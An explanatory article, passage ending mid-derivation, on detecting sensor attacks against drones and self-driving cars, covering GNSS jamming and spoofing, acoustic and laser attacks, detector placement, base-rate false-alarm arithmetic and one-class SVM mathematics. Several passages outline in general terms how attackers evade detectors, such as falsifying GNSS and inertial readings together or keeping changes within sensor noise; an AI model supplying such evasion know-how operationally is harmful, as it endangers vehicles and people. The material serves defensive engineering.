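# Novelty and one-class detection of unknown sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles

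## Sensor attacks on drones and cars, and what a detector can see

Drones, self-driving cars and mobile robots use sensors to steer. A *sensor attack* is deliberate interference that makes a vehicle's sensor report false values or none. An attacker can do this from a distance with a radio transmitter or a laser, without breaking into the vehicle's computers. Engineers have built two broad types of detector for these attacks. A *signature-based detector* raises an alarm when data match a stored description of a known attack, while a *novelty detector* models normal data and raises an alarm when new data differ from them. Many novelty detectors use a *one-class method*, which learns from examples of only one class, in this case normal operation.

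Novelty detection appeals to engineers because no list of attacks is complete. But a novelty detector can only detect an attack that changes the data it receives. Whether an attack does this depends on how the vehicle uses its sensors, how the interference affects them, and the stage of processing at which the detector reads the data.

### From sensor readings to control

Cars, ground robots and drones process data in the same basic stages. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, divides these stages into perception, localization, prediction, planning and control. Perception works out what is around the vehicle, and localization works out where the vehicle is. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into commands for motors, steering and brakes.

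Localization starts from satellite navigation (GNSS, of which the American GPS is one system). A GNSS receiver measures its distance to at least four satellites and solves for its position, velocity and time. These fixes are absolute but noisy. The inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes, measures acceleration and rotation at a high rate. The vehicle can use these measurements to update its position between fixes, but the error grows over time.

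A Kalman filter combines the two. It predicts the vehicle's state from the last estimate and the inertial readings, subtracts the predicted measurement from the one that arrives, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), a study of a widely used open-source drone autopilot, writes a GPS reading under attack as

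$$z(t) = h(x(t)) + a(t) + v(t)$$

where $x$ is the true state, $h$ converts it into what the sensor should report, $v$ is ordinary noise and $a$ is whatever the attacker adds. If the filter multiplies the difference by a gain $K$, the attacker contributes $Ka$ to the correction. The filter has no means of separating $a$ from $v$ except by size and pattern.

Perception uses other sensors, which Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on the perception of road vehicles. A neural network processes the camera image and returns boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence score. LiDAR emits infrared laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Its resolution is coarser than LiDAR's, but it works better in fog and rain. Some cars merge the raw data from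 these sensors before looking for objects (early fusion), while others produce a separate list of objects from each sensor and then match the lists (late fusion).

The platforms differ in how quickly a false reading does harm. A drone needs its IMU just to stay level. In the PX4 autopilot, the low-level controllers run about 400 times a second, according to Zhang and colleagues, so a false rotation reading can reach the motors within milliseconds. A false GNSS position reaches them more slowly, through the filter and the path planner.

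### Kinds of attack and the traces they leave

*Jamming* drowns out the signal a sensor needs, so the sensor reports noise or nothing. GNSS is an easy target because satellite signals arrive weaker than the receiver's own thermal noise. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026) write in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* that the receiver's automatic gain control, a front-end circuit that scales the incoming signal to suit the digital converter, rapidly cuts its gain during interference. The signal-to-noise ratio also falls, and eventually the receiver cannot report a position. Faqir (2025), in *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report*, a presentation for the airline association IATA, calls jamming "usually obvious" and notes that it can be unintentional.

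*Spoofing* feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. A spoofed satellite receiver can keep producing positions, and the signs of the attack depend on how many satellites the attacker imitates. Argo and colleagues distinguish several outcomes. Forged signals too weak to capture the receiver only add noise, much as weak jamming does. If the receiver follows forged signals for some satellites and genuine ones for others, the measured ranges contradict one another, and the position may become biased, uncertain or impossible to compute. If every signal is forged, the position is false but internally consistent. The only signs may then be an unusual power level, a jump in the receiver's clock, or disagreement with the IMU. Accidental spoofing affects the data in the same way. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, someone failed to shut down a signal simulator properly, which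 caused phones within about ten metres to report the wrong date or time.

The ArduPilot study treats added bias, slow drift and *replay* (feeding in readings recorded earlier) as different shapes of the same term $a(t)$. An abrupt bias adds a step to the readings, while drift adds a slope that can be shallow enough to stay within a detector's limits. Replay is hard to detect for a different reason, since each reading was genuine when recorded and has the right range and noise. A detector can recognize replayed readings only by their mismatch with current conditions, for instance when they show straight flight while the gyroscope registers a turn.

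Sound and electromagnetic interference act on the sensor's hardware. Accelerometers and gyroscopes contain microscopic moving parts, and sound at their resonant frequency shakes them, so the sensor reports motion that never happened. The trace is acceleration or rotation that no other instrument registers. Zhang and colleagues consider these attacks limited in practice because the source must be close and well aimed. They also note that flight controllers such as Pixhawk carry several IMUs with different resonances. However, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers small drones, warns that vibration, temperature changes and stray interference in real flight can hide the traces of an attack or set off false alarms. It also describes attackers who falsify GNSS and inertial readings together, which removes the disagreement that a cross-check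 relies on.

Light can blind a camera or paint false features on a road, and timed laser pulses can add points to a LiDAR scan or mask real ones. Forged radio waves can do the same to radar. Khan and colleagues observe that attacks cause cameras to produce wrong labels, LiDAR wrong shapes and positions, and radar wrong motion. Forged objects also tend to break physical rules. They may flicker from frame to frame, or the LiDAR may detect things behind them that a real car would hide. Stickers and specially shaped objects are a borderline case because the camera records an altered stop sign accurately and the error arises in the neural network. A detector that looks for abnormal sensor values therefore has little to detect.

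Despite the number of published attacks, it is uncertain how much they would affect a vehicle's movement. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues catalogued, researchers had tested only 4 against a system with sensor fusion. An object erased from the LiDAR data may still appear in the camera image, in which case the attack fails. The design of the driving software can also prevent an attack from working. One published attack makes a car predict that a parked vehicle will move off, but Apollo, Baidu's driving software, makes no such prediction for a stationary object.

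Khan and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with 41 of their 48 studies manipulating raw sensor input and only 6 aimed at fusion. They are less confident in fusion, however. In a digital simulation, they combined infrared light against the camera with forged LiDAR returns and produced phantom objects that fusion did not filter out. An attack on one sensor leaves the others intact, so a detector can look for disagreement between them. Detection rates measured on such attacks therefore probably overstate how well detectors that compare sensors work.

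### Interference in everyday operation

The threat is routine, at least for satellite navigation. IATA (2026) counted 67% more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more reports of GPS spoofing. In data Faqir presented for January 2023 to September 2024, aircraft systems recorded about 80 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights, while crews reported 0.77 interference events per 1,000. The figures come from different sets of flights, and a lost signal need not mean an attack. Still, the roughly hundredfold gap suggests that a flight without a report may still have had interference, which matters to anyone collecting "normal" data to train a detector.

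In March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant shipping, described heavy jamming and spoofing around the Strait of Hormuz. It reported more than 600 GNSS disruption events in 24 hours, affecting several hundred "maritime assets" (JMIC, 2026). The effects included shifted positions and intermittent loss of signal quality. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) described ships that appeared to be sailing in long straight lines they had never followed. Each point on such a line is an ordinary pair of coordinates, so detecting the error requires the whole track or a second source such as radar.

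Sensor attacks have affected drones more directly. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reported Lithuania's statement that Russian spoofing was steering Ukrainian strike drones off course into NATO airspace. One stray drone hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May 2026.

These cases involve aircraft, ships and drones, not self-driving cars, though cars use the same satellite signals. The laser, sound and forged-radar attacks in the two surveys come from researchers' experiments, so there is far less basis for estimating how often a vehicle will encounter them.

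### Where a detector can sit

A detector close to the antenna has the most information available. Argo and colleagues trace how information is lost at each stage of the receiver: first the raw digital samples and the gain setting, then the outputs of the circuits that track each satellite, then the ranges, and finally the computed position. A jump in signal power is easy to see at the first stage but may not be visible at the last. However, no commercial smartphone that they know of exposes raw samples, although Android phones do provide gain, signal-to-noise ratio and data for computing ranges. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same access problem in cars, and adds that signal-based methods may depend on assumptions about how the attacker has set up the attack. Radio monitoring also cannot detect a laser attack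 on the LiDAR.

Sensor outputs are easier to obtain, and they let a detector compare instruments of different kinds. However, a consistent false position looks like a real one in these outputs, so the detector has to find a conflict with another sensor or with the motion that a model of the vehicle predicts. The difference between the sensor output and the prediction is called a *residual*.

The flight log is the autopilot's record of sensor readings, estimated state and motor commands. It also shows the effects of an attack, such as a sudden correction in attitude or motors working against a tilt that does not exist. But the estimated state may show nothing if sensor fusion suppressed the false reading. If fusion accepted the reading, the log can show the drone exactly on its planned route while the real drone is somewhere else, because the logged route is the fusion filter's own estimate.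 Analysts often read logs only after landing, too late for an alarm to save the flight.

A detector on the in-vehicle network, which carries messages between the vehicle's components, can identify messages that are late, missing or repeated, and commands from the wrong source. A deceived sensor, though, sends its false reading on time and in the correct format.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested five classes of attack on two types of small camera-guided car, in 13-second runs. Delaying or flooding the data stream cut the frame rate and increased lag but barely changed the steering. False lane lines from a projector changed the steering a great deal but left the timing close to normal. A detector would have needed to monitor both, because timing alone would have missed the projector attack and steering alone would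 have missed most of the delays. The cars moved at walking pace in controlled light with a single camera. Only the projector attack came from outside the car; the other four classes assume an attacker who already has access to its software. The measurements may not carry over to road vehicles, but the difference between the attacks' effects on timing and steering follows from how the attacks work.

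### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each reading, or each short window of readings, an *anomaly score*, where higher means less like normal. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a *threshold*. Suppose that a test contains 10,000 windows, 100 of them from periods of attack, with these invented results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked windows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
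| Normal windows | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of attacked windows that raise an alarm, here 90/100, or 90%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal windows that raise an alarm, here 99/9,900, or 1%. At one window per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means 36 false alarms per hour of normal driving.

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90/189, or about 48%. More than half the alarms are false, because normal windows outnumber attacked ones 99 to 1. *F1* combines precision and detection rate into one number, their harmonic mean:

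$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}} \approx 0.62$$

Both precision and F1 depend on the mix of attacked and normal windows in the test data. If the same detector ran on 100 attacked and 100 normal windows, we should expect only one false alarm, and precision would rise to 99% and F1 to 0.94. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%, slightly more than the 98.9% in the table.

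All these figures are measured at a single threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate over every threshold. The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not depend on the proportion of attacks in the test, so it is useful for comparing detectors. But it includes performance at false-alarm rates of 20% or 50%, which are too high for operating a vehicle, and it does not show whether the builder could have found a good threshold without attacks to test it on.

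## Why look for departures from normal instead of known attacks

Signature-based detectors and novelty detectors differ in what the builder must know before an attack. Two other designs lie between them. A *supervised classifier* learns to separate normal data from attack data using labelled examples of both. A detector based on *behaviour rules* checks the vehicle against an engineer's written list of what it may and may not do, and raises an alarm when the vehicle breaks a rule. It does not learn from examples.

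| Detector | What the builder needs in advance | What raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-based | A description of each attack | Data that match a description |
| Supervised classifier | Labelled examples of normal data and of attacks | Data more like the attack examples than the normal ones |
| Behaviour rules | A list of the harms an attacker might cause | A state that the rules forbid |
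| Novelty detector | Normal data and a choice of what to measure | Data unlike the normal examples |

Published work does not always distinguish between detectors that look for departures from normal and detectors that look for known attacks. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of intrusion detection for drones, gives a supervised method as an example of "anomaly-based" detection. Readers therefore have to check what a detector was trained on to know whether it could catch a new attack.

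### One new attack and four detectors

A drone that follows a person or a car keeps its camera steady with a gimbal, a motorised mount. *Banshee* (2026) showed that sound can disturb the gimbal so that the tracking software switches to a different object. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in simulation and also worked on a commercial drone. The paper calls it the first physical attack of its kind, so it is useful to consider how each detector would have responded to it the day before publication.

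A signature-based detector has no signature to match when an attack is new. An engineer can add one after the attack is discovered, but has to decide how general to make it. A broad signature catches more variants of an attack but also raises more false alarms, as Axelsson (2000) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper on computer security. Axelsson also reviews a large evaluation of signature-based detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks.

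A supervised classifier classifies data from an unknown attack using a boundary it learned from other attacks. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, measured how well this works on data from the control network of a gas pipeline. The data contain about 275,000 network packets, 22% of them from 35 types of attack in seven categories. The researchers trained three published classifiers with one category of attack left out at a time, then tested them on that category. One classifier, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), detected 97.8% of malicious parameter commands when it had trained on them and 2.2% when it had not. However, it detected all the attacks in another category without having trained on any of them.

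Part of the explanation is how extreme the false values were. Three of the attack types inject random pressure readings. Two send absurd values, such as 0 or $6.9 \times 10^{31}$, and the classifiers caught these without training on them. The third mostly sends values within the normal range, such as 7.52, and all three classifiers did much worse on it when they hadn't trained on it. A gimbal that turns within its usual range is more like this third type, so a classifier trained on other attacks would probably have missed *Banshee*.

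In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection of Malicious Unmanned Air Vehicles Using Behavior Rule Specifications*, Mitchell and Chen derived behaviour rules for a military drone from seven threats, one rule per threat. The threats include an attacker turning the drone's weapon on its own side or wasting its energy. Under the rules, for example, the drone must keep its landing gear up when away from its home base and use minimum thrust while loitering. A full description of the drone and its control station allows about $10^{28}$ states. Mitchell and Chen merged values that are equivalent under the rules, for example reducing latitude, longitude and altitude to "air base", "air corridor" or "battlespace". This left 4,608 states, 165 safe and 4,443 unsafe.

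A neighbouring drone or the ground station then watches the drone and calculates the share of time it spends in safe states:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i \in S} t_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of safe states the drone passes through, $t_i$ is the time it spends in state $i$, and $T$ is the length of the observation. If $c$ falls below a threshold, the monitor flags the drone as compromised. Mitchell and Chen simulated this with a threshold of 0.9 and a monitor that misreads the drone's state 1% of the time. The monitor wrongly flagged 2.3% of healthy drones. It missed fewer than 0.001% of compromised drones when the attacker attacked at every opportunity, but 35.5% when the attacker attacked only a tenth of the time.

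These rules describe harmful behaviour, not how an attacker causes it, so even a completely new technique can violate one. But a drone that follows the wrong car has its landing gear up, its weapon safe and its thrust at an ordinary level, so it violates none of the rules about those. Another rule might help, which requires the drone's readings to agree with a neighbour's readings of the same thing. It would catch *Banshee* only if a neighbour were tracking the same target and the two compared targets. Mitchell and Chen acknowledge that their detector will miss an attack if the designers overlooked the threat behind it. Their simulation cannot show how often that would happen, because the simulated attackers do harm only by entering states that the rules already list as unsafe.

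Whether the novelty detector caught the attack would have depended on its inputs. If it had learned how the gimbal normally responds to commands, it would have given a high anomaly score to movement without a matching command. If its only inputs were the drone's position, speed and attitude, it would probably have missed the attack, because a drone following a different car still flies normally. The builder of a novelty detector doesn't need a list of attacks but does need to choose what to measure, and the detector can miss an attack that doesn't make those measurements abnormal.

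### The case for novelty detection

The argument for novelty detection has four premises:

1. New types of attack keep appearing.
2. Labelled examples of attacks on vehicles are scarce.
3. Logs of normal operation are plentiful.
4. An attack that matters disturbs the data that the detector reads.

The premises about new attacks and scarce examples are arguments against signatures and supervised classifiers, and plentiful logs make a novelty detector practical to build. Whether the detector will catch anything depends on the last premise, which is the one that can fail.

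New attacks keep appearing. Khan and colleagues found 20 distinct methods of attacking car perception in studies from 2019 to 2025, and more have followed. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes malicious circuits hidden inside a sensor, which make it respond to signals it would otherwise resist. So an engineer can't list every possible attack by studying a sensor's natural weaknesses, because someone may have added others.

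New kinds of interference also appear outside the laboratory. *Chasing Lightning* (2026) traced a series of disturbances in satellite navigation across Europe to a source in space. It found such events on 75 days since 2019, and the worst degraded reception by 10 decibels, a factor of ten. It identified one source with high confidence, the Russian early-warning satellite Cosmos 2546, about seven years after the interference began. Whatever the purpose of the interference, a detector that needed a description of it could not have been built until long after it began.

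*A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) reports that labelled attack data are hard to obtain and that labelling is slow and error-prone. Khanfor and colleagues also list data scarcity as an open problem for drones. Existing examples may cover little of what a vehicle encounters in use. For instance, the physical experiments in *Banshee* used a single drone at low altitude in a confined area for safety reasons.

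Normal logs are plentiful, since a one-hour flight under the PX4 autopilot contains 1.44 million control cycles. The only label they need is that nobody attacked the drone, but that label may be wrong because interference can go unreported. A European operator who collected satellite-navigation logs in 2021 may have unknowingly recorded interference from Cosmos 2546, and a detector trained on those logs could have learned it as normal. Axelsson mentions that an attacker could deliberately teach a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Plentiful logs may also lack variety, as when a thousand summer flights include no examples of ice on the propellers.

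An attacker who works through a sensor has to change the data it reports, but the changed data can still look normal. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) tested malicious software inside the LiDAR of a tactical autonomous vehicle. The software could remove an obstacle from the LiDAR data and cause a collision that the vehicle would otherwise have avoided. A LiDAR scan with no obstacle in it is normal, so a detector that read only the LiDAR would have been unlikely to raise an alarm. The cameras still worked, so comparing the LiDAR data with theirs could have exposed the attack, although the vehicle's own sensor fusion did not prevent the collision.

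The same malicious software could also cut off the LiDAR data entirely. When it did, the vehicle made an emergency stop that looked just like the result of a harmless fault. A novelty detector should detect the missing data, but an operator could not tell from the alarm whether the cause was an attack or a loose cable. A signature-based detector at least identifies the attack it has matched.

### Objections from network security

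Much of the thinking about novelty detection comes from work on computer networks, where it has had well-known critics. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble past examples than at finding new ones. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but a novelty detector has examples only of normal behaviour and must treat everything else as suspect, so it needs an extremely good model of what is normal. Sommer and Paxson thought network traffic varies too much for this to be easy, and they expected machine learning to work better for finding variations of known attacks.

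The pipeline experiment supports half of this argument, since the classifiers detected attacks like those in their training data but missed many others. But all three were trained on attacks, so the experiment does not show how a detector trained only on normal data would have performed. Kus and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that such detectors generally detect attacks less well and raise more false alarms.

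The other half of the objection, about the variability of normal data, applies less well to vehicles. Kus and colleagues argue that industrial systems are much more regular than office networks, since devices report at fixed intervals and the physical process ties their readings together. Vehicles seem to fall between the two. Unlike a pipeline, a vehicle has wind, load and route that change from one trip to the next. But a drone cannot turn without its gyroscope registering the rotation. The objection is weakest for measurements that physics links, such as rotation and direction of travel. It still mostly holds for camera images, because normal streets vary widely in appearance.

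*Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) raises a newer objection. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the makers of a system do not yet know about. The review collected 937 records of such flaws from a 20-year period and concluded that the flaws were new but the attackers' behaviour was familiar. Its main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in 2021. Attackers used it to run their own code on other people's machines, which is a very old goal. The review adds that some zero-day attacks look statistically normal, and warns that research on behaviour-based detectors may overstate how well these detectors catch them.

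The claim about familiar behaviour rests mainly on 42 incidents that the researchers examined to find what made them novel, rather than on all 937 records. Most of the records come from two databases that list exploited software vulnerabilities, so every entry in them involves a vulnerability, regardless of how the attacker behaved. Jibunoh and colleagues point out that Log4Shell existed for more than eight years without any report of a machine-learning detector finding it. This is weak evidence against such detectors, because a flaw that nobody exploits produces no behaviour to detect.

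Physical sensors show a similar pattern, though. The LiDAR malware was a new way to produce known effects, since researchers had already used lasers from outside the vehicle to add and remove obstacles in the sensor data. A novelty detector that reads sensor data can catch these effects without knowing how they were produced, but so can a behaviour rule or a classifier trained on similar effects. If most new sensor attacks are like this, novelty detectors have less advantage over these alternatives than the number of new attacks suggests.

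The review's warning that a new cause need not produce unusual data also applies to vehicles, although a false sensor reading usually conflicts with other instruments unless the attacker deceives those too or keeps the change within the noise. On a computer network, an intruder can sometimes act exactly as a legitimate user would, with no independent measurement to contradict them.

### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

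A detector can catch every attack and still be of little use if attacks are rare. Let $p$ be the share of windows that are under attack, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is correct, which is the detector's precision, is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

People tend to overlook $p$ when they judge a test by its accuracy, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection, using the example of a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct.

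A fleet of drones faces the same arithmetic. Suppose that it makes 1,000 one-hour flights, that a detector scores the data twice a second, and that one flight suffers a 30-second attack. The detector scores 7.2 million windows, and 60 of them are under attack, or 1 in 120,000. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises about 7,200 false alarms. Even if it catches all 60 attacked windows, its precision is

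$$\frac{60}{60 + 7{,}200} \approx 0.8\%$$

On average, a false alarm occurs about every eight minutes of flight. The detection rate is already 100%, so better detection can't solve this. To make half the alarms correct, the builder would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 120,000.

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If the fleet flew near a war zone and 100 of the 1,000 flights suffered such an attack, the same detector would have a precision of about 45%. The number of false alarms that is tolerable also depends on what happens after an alarm. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, ships and factories which suggest that most operators lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false. A drone that responds automatically could tolerate more false alarms if it only reduced the weight given to its satellite position for a few seconds, but not if it landed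 each time.

The usual remedy is to group alarms over time. The simplest method merges consecutive alarms into one event. This gives the operator fewer messages, but it does not improve precision. The 60 alarms from the attack become a single event, so even if the false alarms merged into 720 events, only 1 event in 721 would be real. Flagging every flight that had an alarm is no better, because with about seven false alarms per flight scattered at random, almost every flight would be flagged.

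Requiring several alarms in a row can help much more, because an attack that lasts 30 seconds should keep producing high scores. How much it helps depends on whether false alarms also persist. The table compares two invented cases for the 1,000 flights, both with an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1%. False alarms occur independently in one case, while in the other each has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next window.

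| Consecutive alarms required | False events, independent | False events, persistent | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 7,200 | About 3,600 | None |
| 3 | 0.007 | About 900 | 1 second |
| 10 | Practically none | About 7 | 4.5 seconds |

False alarms can come in runs, because a gust of wind or a faulty sensor usually lasts longer than half a second and the windows may overlap. Requiring three alarms in a row would almost eliminate independent false alarms, but in the persistent case it leaves 900 false events for one real attack. A badly calibrated compass could produce high scores for a whole flight. A builder therefore has to measure the benefit of grouping on long, unbroken recordings of normal operation, because the false-alarm rate alone isn't enough to calculate it.

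Grouping alarms can also hide attacks. Suppose a detector has a 60% chance of catching each attacked window, independently of the others. During a 30-second attack, it is almost certain to produce three alarms in a row but has only about a one in eight chance of producing ten in a row. A one-second attack fills two windows, so even the three-alarm rule would miss it. Waiting for more alarms also delays detection, which matters especially for false rotation readings because they can reach the motors before the second window is complete.

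## One-class SVMs and other methods trained only on normal data

A novelty detector uses a rule to turn each reading into an anomaly score. A reading $x$ is a list of measurements from the same moment, such as speed, tilt and rotation rate. Common rules measure how far a reading lies outside a boundary, how sparse the data around it are, how quickly random cuts of the data isolate it, or how badly a neural network reproduces it. An attack that stands out under one rule can look ordinary under another.

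### The one-class SVM

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed to leave the widest possible gap between them. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) adapted it to data with only one class in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. They wanted to find a simple region and let the builder choose in advance the probability that a new normal reading would fall outside it.

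The method first maps each reading $x$ to a point $\phi(x)$ in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one in the original data. Nobody has to compute $\phi(x)$ itself. The calculations need only the inner product of two such points, which a function called a kernel gives directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x, y) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(y) \rangle = e^{-\gamma \|x - y\|^2}$$

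This kernel equals 1 when two readings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$. Since $k(x,x) = 1$, every vector $\phi(x)$ has length 1, and since the kernel is always positive, the angle between any two of these vectors is less than 90 degrees. Normal readings therefore occupy a patch on one side of a sphere, and a reading unlike all of them is nearly at right angles to every one.

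An ordinary SVM would now look for a plane between the two classes. With only one class available, the one-class SVM separates the data from the origin instead. It finds the plane $\langle w, \phi(x) \rangle = \rho$ by solving

$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi} \; \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, \phi(x_i) \rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

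Here $n$ is the number of training readings, $w$ is a vector perpendicular to the plane, and $\rho/\|w\|$ is the plane's distance from the origin. The first two terms push the plane away from the origin. Some training readings may end up on the wrong side, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which reading $i$ falls short. The parameter $\nu$, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets the penalty for these shortfalls. A small $\nu$ gives them a heavy penalty, so few readings end up on the wrong side.

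Software usually solves an equivalent problem, called the dual, which gives each training reading a weight $\alpha_i$:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \;\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The weights determine the plane through $w = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi(x_i)$. The sum in the dual is large when heavily weighted readings resemble one another, so the solution tends to put weight on readings at the edges of the data and little or none on those in the crowded middle. Readings with a weight above zero are the *support vectors*, and the detector can discard the rest. It compares a new reading with the support vectors:

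$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x)$$

The one-class SVM accepts a reading $x$ as normal if $f(x) \ge \rho$ and raises an alarm otherwise. Any training reading whose weight is strictly between zero and the maximum lies on the plane, so $\rho$ equals the value of $f$ at that reading. Because $f$ is high for familiar readings, the anomaly score is $\rho - f(x)$, with a threshold of zero.

Schölkopf and colleagues proved that $\nu$ is an upper bound on the share of training readings that the detector rejects and a lower bound on the share that become support vectors. Both bounds follow from the constraints in the dual problem, where the weights add up to 1 and no reading can have a weight above $1/(\nu n)$. Every rejected reading has this maximum weight, so there can be at most $\nu n$ rejected readings. It also takes at least $\nu n$ support vectors for the weights to reach a total of 1. With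 10,000 training readings and $\nu = 0.01$, the detector rejects at most 100 of them and keeps at least 100 as support vectors.

These bounds apply only to the training readings. They give no detection rate, because they are calculated without attack data. They also don't limit the false-alarm rate on later flights, which can be higher if the weather or load differs from that in the training data.

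### A one-class SVM with two training readings

A case small enough to work by hand shows how much the bounds leave open. Suppose that a detector has two training readings of a single measurement, 0 and 1, and that $\nu$ is anything below 1. The dual treats the two readings identically, so each gets a weight of 1/2. At $\gamma = 1$, the kernel between them is $e^{-1} = 0.368$, and the cut-off is the value of $f$ at either one:

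$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.368) = 0.684$$

A new reading of 0.5 is 0.5 away from both, so $f(0.5) = e^{-0.25} = 0.779$ and the detector accepts it. For a reading of 2, $f(2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(e^{-4} + e^{-1}) = 0.193$, so the detector rejects it. The table shows the same calculation with a larger $\gamma$.

| New reading | $f$ at $\gamma = 1$ (cut-off 0.684) | $f$ at $\gamma = 10$ (cut-off 0.500) |
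|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.684, accepted | 0.500, accepted |
| 0.01 | 0.688, accepted | 0.4995, rejected |
| 0.5 | 0.779, accepted | 0.082, rejected |
| 2 | 0.193, rejected | 0.00002, rejected |

At $\gamma = 1$ the detector accepts everything from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 10$ it accepts almost nothing but the training readings, and even 0.01 raises an alarm. Both detectors satisfy the bounds for every $\nu$ below 1, since neither rejects a training reading and both use the two readings as support vectors. The detector accepts 0.5 when $\gamma$ is below about 2.4 and rejects it when $\gamma$ is higher, and the data give no reason to choose a value on one side rather than the other.

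If 0 and 1 were a drone's tilt when hovering and when cruising, a reading of 0.5 could be a harmless transition between them or a false value. Tax and Duin (2001) explain that ordinary classification uses examples from both sides of the boundary, while one-class methods have examples from only one side, which makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit. *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues, 2018) explains that, in general, a detector reports too many anomalies when $\gamma$ is too large and misses many when it is too small. It then proposes a way to choose $\gamma$ from normal data alone.

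The units matter too, because the kernel depends on a single distance across all the measurements. Suppose a drone's altitude normally varies by 5 metres and its rotation rate by 0.1 radians per second. A false rotation rate of 1 radian per second is ten times the normal variation, but it adds only about 1 to the squared distance, while an ordinary change in altitude adds 25. Builders therefore rescale the measurements first, usually so that each has the same spread. This keeps altitude from dominating the distance, but also gives an uninformative measurement as much influence as a useful one.

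The one-class SVM also needs a lot of computation and memory on long recordings. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) states that kernel methods scale at least quadratically with the number of training readings unless the builder uses an approximation. A one-hour drone flight with 1.44 million control cycles would produce a table of about two trillion kernel values. Even at $\nu = 0.01$, the detector would have at least 14,400 support vectors and would have to compare every new reading with each of them. In practice the builder would have to thin out the data.

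### Support vector data description

David Tax and Robert Duin took a more direct approach to the same problem in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (1999). Their method, now called support vector data description (SVDD), puts the smallest possible sphere around the normal data. Ruff and colleagues write it with the same parameter $\nu$:

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi} \; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x_i) - c\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

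The centre $c$ is a weighted average of the training points, $c = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi(x_i)$, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from it:

$$\|\phi(x) - c\|^2 = k(x,x) - 2\sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x) + \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j)$$

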